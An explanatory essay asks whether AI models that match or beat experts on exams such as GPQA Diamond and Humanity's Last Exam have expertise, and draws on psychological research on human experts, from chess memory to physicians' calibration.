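# Does matching experts on exams make an AI system an expert?

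## What is claimed when an AI system matches experts on an exam?

An AI model reaches exam parity when it scores as well as qualified people on a set of written questions with known answers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done so on difficult science exams, and developers now describe their models as "PhD-level" or "expert-level". Someone who consults an expert ordinarily expects correct answers, but also reliability, calibrated uncertainty (a sense of when one is likely to be wrong), tacit know-how (skill that one cannot fully put into words), and the ability to spot errors, recognise badly posed questions and work on a problem for a long time. A model could match experts on an exam and have all, some or none of these traits.

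### The "PhD-level" claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the claim in August 2025, when the company released GPT-5. At the launch he compared using the model to talking with "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", as quoted in Pique Newsmagazine's *OpenAI releases GPT-5*. He had told journalists the day before that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025), and IEEE Spectrum quotes him on having a "team of Ph.D.-level experts in your pocket". Taken literally, the first two remarks describe what talking to the model is like. The words "in anything" and "on demand" suggest a stronger claim, that the user now has whatever a human expert would have supplied.

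In the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, Altman says GPT-3 felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, and he ranks GPT-5 above both. This ranking assumes that intelligences can be placed on a single line with human beings as the benchmark, an assumption that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes. OpenAI went further in September 2026, when it presented GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), though whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived is a separate dispute.

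Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, rejected the "PhD" label at an All-In podcast summit in 2025, and Futurism quotes him calling it "nonsense". He granted that the systems had some PhD-level capabilities. Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as nonsense* reports his objection that they did not perform at that level across the board and could not, as great scientists can, spot a pattern in one subject and apply it in another. Hassabis competes with OpenAI, and he was speaking of that year's models. But he was objecting to the inference from some PhD-level capabilities to PhD-level ability in general, and a better model does not by itself make that inference sound.

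### GPQA Diamond

Much of the support for the label "expert" comes from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". It was released in 2023 and consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists in those fields. The questions are called "Google-proof" because, as From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* summarises, doctoral candidates in other fields had to be unable to solve them, despite being highly skilled and having an incentive to succeed. Developers mostly report results on GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, which has 198 questions.

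OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the 2024 post that introduced its model o1, the company reported that o1 was the first model to surpass the PhD holders. It added that this did not imply that o1 was more capable than a PhD in every respect.

The score that o1 had to beat was lower than the word "expert" suggests. From the New World gives 65% as the experts' accuracy on GPQA and attributes many of their errors to slips on very hard questions. The usual expert baseline for GPQA Diamond is 69.7%. baoilleach (2026), a personal blog, questions that baseline because a chemist answering physics questions is no longer an expert, much like a Python programmer taking a test on Java. The blog then estimates how well scientists do outside their own field. Suppose a third of the questions fall in each expert's own science and the expert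 gets all of those right. Those questions contribute 33.3 points of the 69.7, which leaves 36.4 points from the other two thirds, or about 55% correct. A perfect score in the expert's own field is hard to reconcile with the 65% accuracy and the slips, so the 55% is best taken as an illustration. Even so, "better than the experts" can mean better than individuals who were partly answering questions outside their field.

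A model's answer counts as correct only if the right letter appears in the right place. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, awards no points when the output departs from the required format, so a model can score lower than random guessing would. Epoch has also compared developers' self-reported Diamond scores with those from its own runs, which it considers the better estimate of a model's actual accuracy. In November 2026, the highest Diamond score on LLM Reference's *GPQA*, a public leaderboard, was 96.4%, which the leaderboard attributes to Epoch's run of Google's Gemini 4 Argon the month before. The lowest score listed is 25.2%, about what guessing among four options would give. A model that scores 96.4% gets only about seven of the 198 questions wrong, so Diamond can hardly separate the best models from one another any more. baoilleach points out that Diamond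 could never have measured performance beyond the human level, since three specialists working together should get every question right.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a harder test, appeared in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics (the largest share, at 41%) to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised the work and offered $500,000 in prizes. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

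The organisers selected difficult questions by testing each submission on several leading models. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model answered correctly, to allow for lucky guesses. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 qualifying questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and narrowed down. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private to detect models that had merely learned the public ones.

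A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grades each answer by comparing it with the contributor's answer, which serves as the key. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any other solution, so "correct" means "agrees with the key". The key itself is open to dispute. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, and a later audit estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set and about 18% for a sample in biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement does not prove that the key is wrong, however. Phan and colleagues describe cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter but that the others had missed.

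"Expert-level" describes the people who wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, and Phan and colleagues tabulate results only for models. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in models, puts the average accuracy of human experts above 90%, but the passage describes no group of people who took the exam, and the figure is hard to reconcile with an audit in which experts disputed more than one answer in seven. Until someone measures qualified people on the exam, its results cannot establish exam parity in the sense given above.

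In the organisers' first runs, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature* a year later, gave a best result of 25.3%, for GPT-5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) takes that number from the company's own table and warns that such figures are claims rather than independent tests. The rise is large, but the early and late scores do not measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's model could use tools. The early scores were low partly by design, as the organisers acknowledge, because they had removed the questions that models could answer at the time. Anyone who built a model after the release also had access to the public questions.

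The organisers also write in the *Nature* article that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions. It "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", because the exam consists of structured academic problems and leaves out open-ended research. When OpenAI introduced its own science benchmark, FrontierScience, it similarly said that models could already support the parts of research that involve structured reasoning, while scientists still relied on human judgment to frame problems and validate results.

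### What a score can support

Testing specialists call each question on a test an item, and the quality the test is meant to measure, such as clinical competence, the construct. They can't observe the construct directly, so they infer it from the answers. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so the same score can support one conclusion but not another. No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* gives the example of a candidate who saw the exam the night before. Even if every answer is right, the score supports no conclusion about what the candidate knows.

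Much of the evidence for validity is correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. If people who do well on a written driving test also tend to drive well, the correlation is positive, and an examiner can use test scores to predict driving ability. But the prediction depends on the population. Most learners who pass the written test have also been taking lessons in a car. Someone who had memorised the booklet but never driven would pass too, and the correlation found among learners would not be evidence of how well that person drives.

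"Reliability" can mean that a person or model performs correctly and consistently across repeated attempts, rewordings and conditions, or that a test's scores are repeatable. A model can have repeatable scores and still be unreliable in the first sense. Suppose a model scores 80% every time it takes an exam but misses a different, random fifth of the items each time. Its total score is perfectly repeatable, but it answers only 64% of the items correctly on both of two sittings (0.8 × 0.8). A user who needs the same right answer twice would find it rather unreliable.

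Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, applied similar ideas to language models soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI had advertised the model's results on professional exams, including a reported 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. In their reply, AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor make two separate complaints.

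A model may do well on an exam because its training data contained the questions, a problem known as contamination. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a site for coding contests, and none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then found that it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 could also produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. This is strong evidence of memorisation in coding. For the other exams, Narayanan and Kapoor had no clean way to sort questions by date, and they did not settle whether GPT-4 had memorised those questions too.

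Their other objection applies even if none of the test questions appeared in the model's training data. That data will still contain examples close to almost any exam question, so the model can succeed with shallower reasoning than a human candidate needs. Professional exams also overweight subject knowledge, which models are good at, and underweight practical skills, which are harder to test on paper. "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day," they write. They cite the linguist Emily Bender for the general point that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when applied to bots.

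Original questions and private test sets have since largely addressed the worry about contamination, but not the other complaint, about how exam questions relate to professional work. Exam conditions also matter. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* found that the model's score on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam changed significantly when the prompt included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, so the score reflects both the model and its set-up.

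### The argument and its rival

One can put the case against reading expertise off an exam score as an argument in five steps.

1. To call someone an expert is to presume several traits beyond correct answers.
2. In people, exam scores are evidence of those traits.
3. They are evidence because of how people acquire competence: the training that prepares a candidate for the exam tends to build the other traits too.
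4. Models acquire exam skill in a different way.
5. So exam parity alone does not license the presumption that a model has the traits.

The first three premises are about people. If the traits hardly went together even in human experts, premise 2 would fail and exam scores would be weaker evidence about anyone. Premise 4 is about machines. VentureBeat's *Why exams intended for humans might not be good benchmarks for GPT-4* makes this claim directly, saying that models often obtain and use knowledge in ways incompatible with how people do. If that is right, the same score may mean different things in the two groups, which testers call a failure of measurement invariance. A model may still have all the traits, and the conclusion is only that someone should check.

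On the rival view, answering thousands of hard new questions is itself good evidence of general competence. Humanity's Last Exam was designed to rule out trivial explanations for success. It asked for original questions, removed those that a web search could easily answer, and included some that draw on contributors' own experiments and are difficult to verify from the literature. A system that does well across a hundred subjects under those conditions must have abilities that transfer from one problem to the next, which is close to what people mean by competence. Many of the questions also require a long chain of reasoning to reach a single exact answer. One uncorrected error makes the answer wrong, so a solver that couldn't catch its errors would seldom succeed. On this account, a sufficiently difficult exam already tests several of the expert traits, though indirectly.

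The rival view also has an answer to premise 4. Examiners do not ask how a candidate learned. A self-taught mathematician gets credit for solving the problems without the usual years of supervised training, and it seems arbitrary to hold an unusual education against only machines. A defender of the argument can reply that the self-taught mathematician must have understood the subject to pass, because human memory is far too small to hold near-copies of most exam questions. This reply is good for public exams whose questions closely resemble many in the training data, but much weaker for a private set of original questions.

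Both sides accept that a high score is evidence of something, but they disagree about how much it shows. Arguments about how models learn are unlikely to settle this, but measuring the traits directly in high-scoring and low-scoring models could. If models with higher exam scores also have more of the traits, the conclusion will lose most of its practical importance, even if premise 4 is true.

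## What do human experts have besides knowledge?

Before looking for expert traits in a model, we need to know why we expect them in human experts. Psychologists have mostly studied expertise by giving people of different skill levels the same task and looking at how they differ. Some of the differences would surprise a layperson.

### Chess positions and chunking

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think about their next move. He found no large differences in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but masters were good at coming up with the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. He also showed players a position from a real game for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically placed 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and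 players below master level did much worse.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's memory was therefore better only for the kinds of arrangements that come up in chess.

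Their explanation is chunking. Short-term memory holds only a few items at a time, but an item can be a chunk, a familiar group of pieces such as a castled king behind its pawns. A player with room for five chunks of four or five pieces each can hold 20 to 25 pieces. A beginner, who has to store the pieces almost one by one, runs out of room much sooner. A random board contains few familiar groups, so the master has little advantage over the beginner.

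Chase and Simon timed the gaps between placements and treated a pause of more than two seconds as a boundary between chunks. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. They had expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 on average and the others 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger structures, or fill in some pieces from his knowledge of what positions usually look like.

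Because the study included only one master, its exact numbers don't mean much, but the general pattern has held up. *Expert Memory*, a comparison of four theories of chess memory, finds that chunking is consistent with most of the data but that template theory fits better. In template theory, masters also store large patterns with slots for the details of a particular position. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, a 1996 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) found that experts have a slight but robust advantage even on random boards, apparently because a few meaningful groups of pieces turn up by chance.

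In a follow-up test, the master recognised four of nine positions as coming from games he knew. He recalled 83% of the pieces in those four and 79% in the other five, so having seen a game before hardly helped him. Earlier exposure seems to have helped GPT-4 far more on the Codeforces problems.

### How physicists see a problem

Chunks are still a kind of knowledge, though a master could not write them all down as facts about chess. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter of the National Academies' *How People Learn* (2000), says more generally that experts' knowledge cannot be reduced to isolated facts or propositions. The best-known evidence on how experts organise what they know comes from physics.

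In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. They asked both groups to sort the problems into piles by how they would solve them, without actually solving them. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average. The undergraduates sorted largely by the objects in the problems, putting rotating discs in one pile and blocks on inclined planes in another. The PhD students sorted by the physical law needed to solve the problems, such as conservation of energy, even when the objects had nothing in common. They also took longer, 18 minutes compared with 12, possibly because they had to work out more about each problem before they could place it.

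Experts and novices differ in problem representation, the mental model of a problem that a solver builds before and during the solution. To check their interpretation, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems for people to sort, varying the objects and the governing laws separately. A novice sorted entirely by surface features and put two problems under "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although both required conservation of momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one problem by the intended law.

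Experts also knew when a law applied. In one task, experts and novices said everything they could about inclined planes. One novice described the angle, the block and the friction at length and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with the laws one might use and the conditions for using each. In another task, experts explained their choice of method by features they had to infer from the problem statement, such as the absence of external forces. Yet when another group of experts and novices circled the words that made a problem hard or easy, the novices circled nearly all the words that the experts did. So the novices noticed the right words but could not infer as much from them.

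Two of the novices in these studies had earned an A in their mechanics course. When Chi and colleagues asked them for the "basic approach" to a problem, they either described problem-solving very generally or started writing down equations. Neither could name a method at the level the experts did. Two students are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show that a person can do well in a course without representing its problems as an expert would. Experts and novices also differ less sharply than the sorting results alone would suggest. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that misleading surface similarities hurt experts too, and that novices could use principles.

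### Practice and the test of performance

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson thought researchers should be stricter about whom they call an expert. In his expert-performance approach, an investigator gives people representative tasks from a domain under the same conditions and counts as experts those who consistently do better. In chess, one such task is to choose a move in an unfamiliar position. The alternative is to select experts by credentials or reputation and then study how they reason. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn against making a type of reasoning the standard for expertise. Someone could have the reputation and reason in the expected way without getting better results.

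Ericsson attributed superior performance mainly to deliberate practice. In 1993 he and two colleagues asked violinists at a music academy to estimate how much they had practised alone. By age 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. In Ericsson's account, the kind of practice matters as well as the hours. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) describe deliberate practice as work in which a qualified teacher assesses the individual student, then sets a goal the student can keep in mind and an exercise that gives immediate feedback. The student tries the exercise repeatedly and corrects each attempt.

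To improve through practice, students need to notice their own mistakes. A violinist compares the sound she wants with the sound she produced, and works on the difference. Ericsson and Harwell cite video recordings of children aged seven to nine who played an assigned piece through a few times, did not recognise their errors, and hardly improved. People can also practise for many hours without getting better. Older professional pianists had practised for about 57,700 hours on average, compared with about 17,900 for young experts, but did not outperform them. Much of the older pianists' later practice had gone into maintaining their level.

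How much of the difference between people does practice explain? Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between accumulated practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the variation in one quantity goes along with variation in the other, so practice explained about 12% of the variance in performance. The figure differed widely between domains:

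| Domain | Variance in performance explained by practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 26% |
| Music | 21% |
| Sports | 18% |
| Education | 4% |
| Professions | less than 1% |

The number for professions comes from only seven results covering 321 people, and the correlation of 0.05 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that practice does nothing for a pilot or a programmer, but it also doesn't support the common assumption that more hours in a profession make someone better at it. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, and only 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. Larrick and Feiler give a reason to expect such a gap. People learn from experience when it gives them accurate feedback, which it can do only if the task is predictable.

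Ericsson and Harwell reply that most of the pooled studies did not measure deliberate practice. One counted the hours that nursing students spent in lectures and seminars. Another counted both the hours athletes spent in individual coaching and the hours they spent watching their sport on television. International athletes had eight times as many hours of coaching as state-level athletes, but the state-level athletes watched nearly twice as much television coverage. Adding these hours together hides the difference in coaching, which is the one that matters. After excluding the studies that failed their criteria, Ericsson and Harwell estimated that deliberate practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error, such as people's imperfect memory of how much they practised years ago.

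The complaint about definitions is a good one, and *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* also objects that many of the studies ignored whether practice was individualised. But the uncorrected 29% is close to the 26% that Macnamara and colleagues had found for games, so the size of the disagreement depends largely on the correction. Studies that logged practice as it happened found that it explained 5% of the variance, against 20% for studies that relied on interviews. One would expect the opposite if bad memory were hiding a strong effect, though the logged studies may have differed in other ways too. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, also repeated the violinist study with a double-blind procedure and did not replicate its core finding. Even the 61% leaves well over a third of the variance unexplained,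 so on either side's numbers the only way to know whether someone performs like an expert is to test their performance.

### From rules to intuition

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, described how a skill changes as a person gains experience. Their model, which dates from 1980, is now usually given in five stages:

1. A novice follows rules that ignore the context, such as changing gear at a fixed speed.
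2. An advanced beginner also notices features of the situation, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A competent performer chooses a goal and a plan, and so decides which features matter.
4. A proficient performer sees at once what kind of situation it is but still thinks about what to do.
5. An expert sees the situation and what to do about it, normally without deliberating.

The brothers used the model to argue against expert systems, programs built from rules that engineers had collected by interviewing experts. They thought an expert who has to state rules falls back on the ones learned as a beginner and leaves out what experience has added. This doesn't settle whether text can convey such tacit knowledge. The model mostly describes how skill feels to skilled people, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from the chess and physics experiments. But it is consistent with Chase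 and Simon's claim that masters perceive quickly and unconsciously what they once had to reason out slowly and consciously.

Ericsson disagreed with the last stage. Ericsson and Harwell argue that people let everyday skills become automatic to save effort, but expert performers resist this and keep refining their mental representations to have more control. Experts can also report their thoughts when asked to think aloud while planning. The physics results fit Ericsson's view better, since the PhD students sorted more slowly than the novices and the experts could state the conditions under which a law applies. The two views may partly describe different moments, since a master can see a candidate move immediately and still spend ten minutes checking it.

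Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, who studied learning in Japan, drew a different distinction in 1986. A routine expert has mastered a set of procedures and performs them quickly and accurately. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedures work, and so can invent new ones and recognise when a familiar one does not apply. The usual example is two sushi chefs, one who makes the same few pieces perfectly and another who keeps creating new menus. Most people fall somewhere between the two, and the difference can depend on the job, since a chef at a restaurant with a fixed menu has little reason to experiment. Hatano and Inagaki thought adaptive expertise grows where conditions vary, where people are free to experiment without a reward at stake, and where the surrounding culture values understanding over speed.

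An exam with only familiar kinds of problems does not distinguish routine experts from adaptive experts, because a routine expert can solve every problem on it. The original questions in Humanity's Last Exam distinguish them better, but candidates still only have to answer questions that someone else has posed.

### Where experts excel and fall short

In 2006 Michelene Chi, who had led the physics study, listed seven ways experts excel and seven ways they fall short. Experts produce the best solutions, detect features that novices miss, and spend time analysing a problem qualitatively before they calculate. They also monitor their own understanding and errors, choose better strategies, use whatever resources are available, and recall what they know with little effort.

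Her list of experts' failings is just as relevant to what a layperson may presume about them. Expertise is limited to its domain. A runner in a memory study learned to recall over 84% of the digit groups in sessions of 200 to 300 digits by treating the groups as running times, dates and ages. When the experimenters switched to letters, his memory span fell back to about six consonants. Experts can also be overconfident, gloss over details, and depend on cues from the usual context. They can be inflexible when a task's rules change, and biased towards explanations from their own specialty. They are often poor at predicting how well novices will do.

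Chi lists self-monitoring among experts' strengths and overconfidence among their weaknesses. An expert may be good at noticing a wrong step in a calculation and still be too sure of a forecast. Calibrated uncertainty is therefore a less reliable part of human expertise than, say, seeing the structure of a problem. Comparisons of models with experts on calibration should use how well calibrated experts actually are, not an ideal that many of them fail to meet.

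### The six traits and the written exam

Together these accounts support the six expert traits, but not equally well. Reliability has the clearest basis, because Ericsson defined expertise partly by reproducible performance. Error detection has two sources, self-monitoring and the corrections that deliberate practice requires.

The evidence that experts recognise badly posed questions is more indirect, because none of the experiments above tested whether people would object to a question with no answer. The inference is that someone who knows the conditions under which a law applies should notice when a problem fails to meet them. Chase and Simon's master did something similar when he complained afterwards that certain positions had looked "unreasonable".

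Sustained work is the trait with the weakest support. The chess and physics tasks took minutes, and practising the violin for years is not the same as carrying one project through to the end. The expert-performance approach implies this trait only in domains whose representative tasks are long, such as research and engineering.

An ordinary written exam directly tests whether a candidate can produce correct answers. It tests the other traits indirectly if having them tends to raise the score.

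| Trait | Account that supports it | Does a written exam sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Expert-performance approach | Indirectly. Candidates need steady performance across many items, but they answer each item only once. |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Self-monitoring, with overconfidence as a known failing | Not at all, unless candidates state their confidence or lose marks for wrong answers. |
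| Tacit know-how | Chunking; the later Dreyfus stages | Indirectly. Quick recognition helps with some items, but manual skill does not come up. |
| Error detection | Deliberate practice; self-monitoring | Indirectly. Candidates who catch their slips score higher. |
| Recognising badly posed questions | Problem representation; adaptive expertise | Not at all. Examiners try to remove such questions. |
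| Sustained work | Expert-performance approach, where representative tasks are long | Not at all. An exam lasts hours at most. |

Indirect sampling is weak evidence when candidates can earn the same mark in different ways. Suppose two candidates both score 90%. One rarely makes mistakes, and the other makes many but checks her work and corrects most of them. An employer cannot tell from the score which of them to hire to check other people's calculations. An examiner could find out by giving both candidates a page of incorrect calculations and asking them to find the mistakes.

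## Do the traits of expertise go together in people?

An employer who knows only that a candidate scored 90% on an exam might expect her to be good at checking calculations, because people who are good at one part of a job are often good at the rest. How reasonable this is depends on how closely the traits of expertise go together, which varies a lot between professions.

### Why the traits might co-occur

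People usually acquire the traits at the same time. British doctors training as general practitioners see patients while studying for a written exam and a clinical exam, which they take four or five years after qualifying. Feedback also links the traits. A trainee who soon hears that her diagnosis was wrong can correct what she knows and learn how often she is wrong. General ability may contribute too. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a quick learner may pick up facts, good judgment and the habit of checking with equal ease.

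Employers and licensing bodies strengthen the pattern by turning away people who lack one of the traits. American doctors, for instance, must earn a medical degree and pass a three-step licensing exam. Such selection can justify presuming that an expert has a trait even if the trait doesn't correlate with exam scores. If medical schools never graduate a student who cannot take a patient's history, patients may presume that any doctor can take one, whatever the doctor's exam scores.

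Some experiments do find several traits together. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* compares experts with novices on a complex, moderately ill-structured problem. The experts used less information, but what they used was more diagnostic, and they weighed non-numerical information more consistently. Their judgments were more accurate and closer to one another, and they were more confident. However, the researchers had predicted that experts' advantage would be largest on this kind of problem and smaller on problems with much more or much less structure. Experts who are more accurate and more confident than novices may also still be overconfident.

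### Rain and pneumonia

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. American forecasters have issued such probabilities nationwide since 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both rain and temperature. For temperature, a forecaster can give a range and the probability that the day's maximum will fall inside it, a format tested in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974). *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1981 review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, also describes weather forecasters as quite well calibrated and notes that they typically have several years of experience assessing probabilities.

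Doctors at an outpatient clinic did less well with possible cases of pneumonia. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published in 1981) found that they overestimated the probability that their patients had the disease. But they did respond to how predictive each symptom was, and they appeared to take account of how common pneumonia was. They were therefore better at discrimination, here the ability to separate likely cases from unlikely ones, than at calibration. Suppose a doctor gives a probability of 60% to patients with telling symptoms and 20% to the rest, when only 15% and 5% of them have pneumonia. She ranks the two groups correctly, but her probabilities are four times too high.

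The comparison is a little unfair to doctors. A forecaster states probabilities every day and soon finds out whether it rained, while a doctor rarely has to give a probability for a diagnosis and may never see the patient again. Doctors may also tend to give high estimates because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than treating a healthy patient. Even so, a patient who believed the doctors' numbers would have been misled.

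Doctors also differed in what they did with their estimates. In Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, most physicians seemed to treat a patient as having pneumonia once they estimated the probability to be above some threshold, but the threshold varied widely between physicians. Two doctors could therefore agree on the probability and still treat the same patient differently.

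### Doctors with more experience

If practice built all the traits together, more experienced doctors should give better care. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 59 articles with 62 sets of results that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care.

| Performance as experience increases | Sets of results |
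|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 (52%) |
| Worse on some outcomes, no association on others | 13 (21%) |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) |
| No association | 13 (21%) |
| Better on some outcomes, no association on others | 1 (2%) |
| Better on every outcome | 1 (2%) |

All 12 studies of knowledge found that doctors with more experience knew less. Among 56 family doctors, for example, scores on a test about high blood pressure correlated at −0.55 with years since graduation. The evidence on deaths is less decisive. In the strongest study of health outcomes, which covered 39,007 heart attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the patient's doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so the estimate is slightly less than two standard errors from zero. Comparing older with younger doctors also doesn't separate the effects of ageing from those of training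 in an earlier era.

The review is good evidence against assuming that quality of care rises with experience, and it fits Macnamara and colleagues' finding that practice hardly explained performance in the professions. But it is not evidence that knowledge and good care fail to go together. Doctors with more experience knew less, and in 14 of 19 studies they also followed standards of treatment less closely on at least some measures. One would expect this if the two do go together and both decline when a doctor falls out of date.

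Error detection also seems to decline with age. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* reports that older physicians were worse at noticing when a research abstract claimed too much. Physicians who had led research were better at it, but they also tended to be too critical of abstracts with appropriate conclusions, so part of their advantage may have come from being more critical in general.

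### Experts who contradict themselves

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they set out what they agreed on, including that people often reach different conclusions when they judge the same case again.

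The most dramatic evidence they cite is a study Lewis Goldberg published in 1970. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from a pool of 861 patients who had been diagnosed independently. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that weighted the test's 11 scales to reproduce that clinician's judgments as closely as possible. When he tested the clinicians and their formulas on the same new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

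This is surprising, because the formula uses no information that the clinician doesn't have. It does better because it applies her usual weights every time, while she gives a scale more weight on some days than on others. If these lapses are random, we can calculate how much they limit her accuracy. Suppose that judgments made with her usual weights every time would have a correlation of 0.50 with the true diagnosis, and that her actual judgments of the same cases on two occasions have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Her actual judgments will then have a correlation of only 0.50 × √0.64 = 0.40 with the diagnosis.

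In a large meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth found the same effect as Goldberg across many studies of judgment and concluded that inconsistency was crucial in explaining it. Kahneman and Klein, who cite the meta-analysis, think inconsistency is the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result. That is slightly too strong, since a simple formula also leaves out any complicated rules that a clinician applies consistently but wrongly.

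Some of these clinicians would not count as experts by Ericsson's standard. But a patient usually has only a clinician's credentials to judge by, and in this field credentials are a poor predictor of reliability.

### Which fields produce competent experts

Long-term political forecasting is an extreme case. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated and experienced experts. According to Kahneman and Klein, the results fifteen years later showed that the experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to large-scale history being too complex for anyone to predict far ahead. If they are right, the experts may still have been competent at other things, such as explaining how a parliament works.

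Why did some researchers find experts impressive and others find them hardly better than laypeople? Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked at static domains such as physics. Much of the classic research on expertise comes from chess and physics, so it probably makes the traits look more closely connected than they are in many other jobs. Shanteau sorted occupations by the evidence on how well their experienced members performed:

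| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

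Competence was more common where outcomes were predictable, experience was plentiful, feedback was good, and the thing being judged stayed the same.

Kahneman and Klein reduce this to two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition:

1. The environment is regular enough to contain cues to what will happen. A burning building probably shows signs that it is about to collapse. Public information about a company is unlikely to reveal where its share price will go, because the price already reflects it.
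2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still contain chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but her skill shows over time. Feedback has to be accurate as well as fast. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands, he infected the patients and made his predictions come true.

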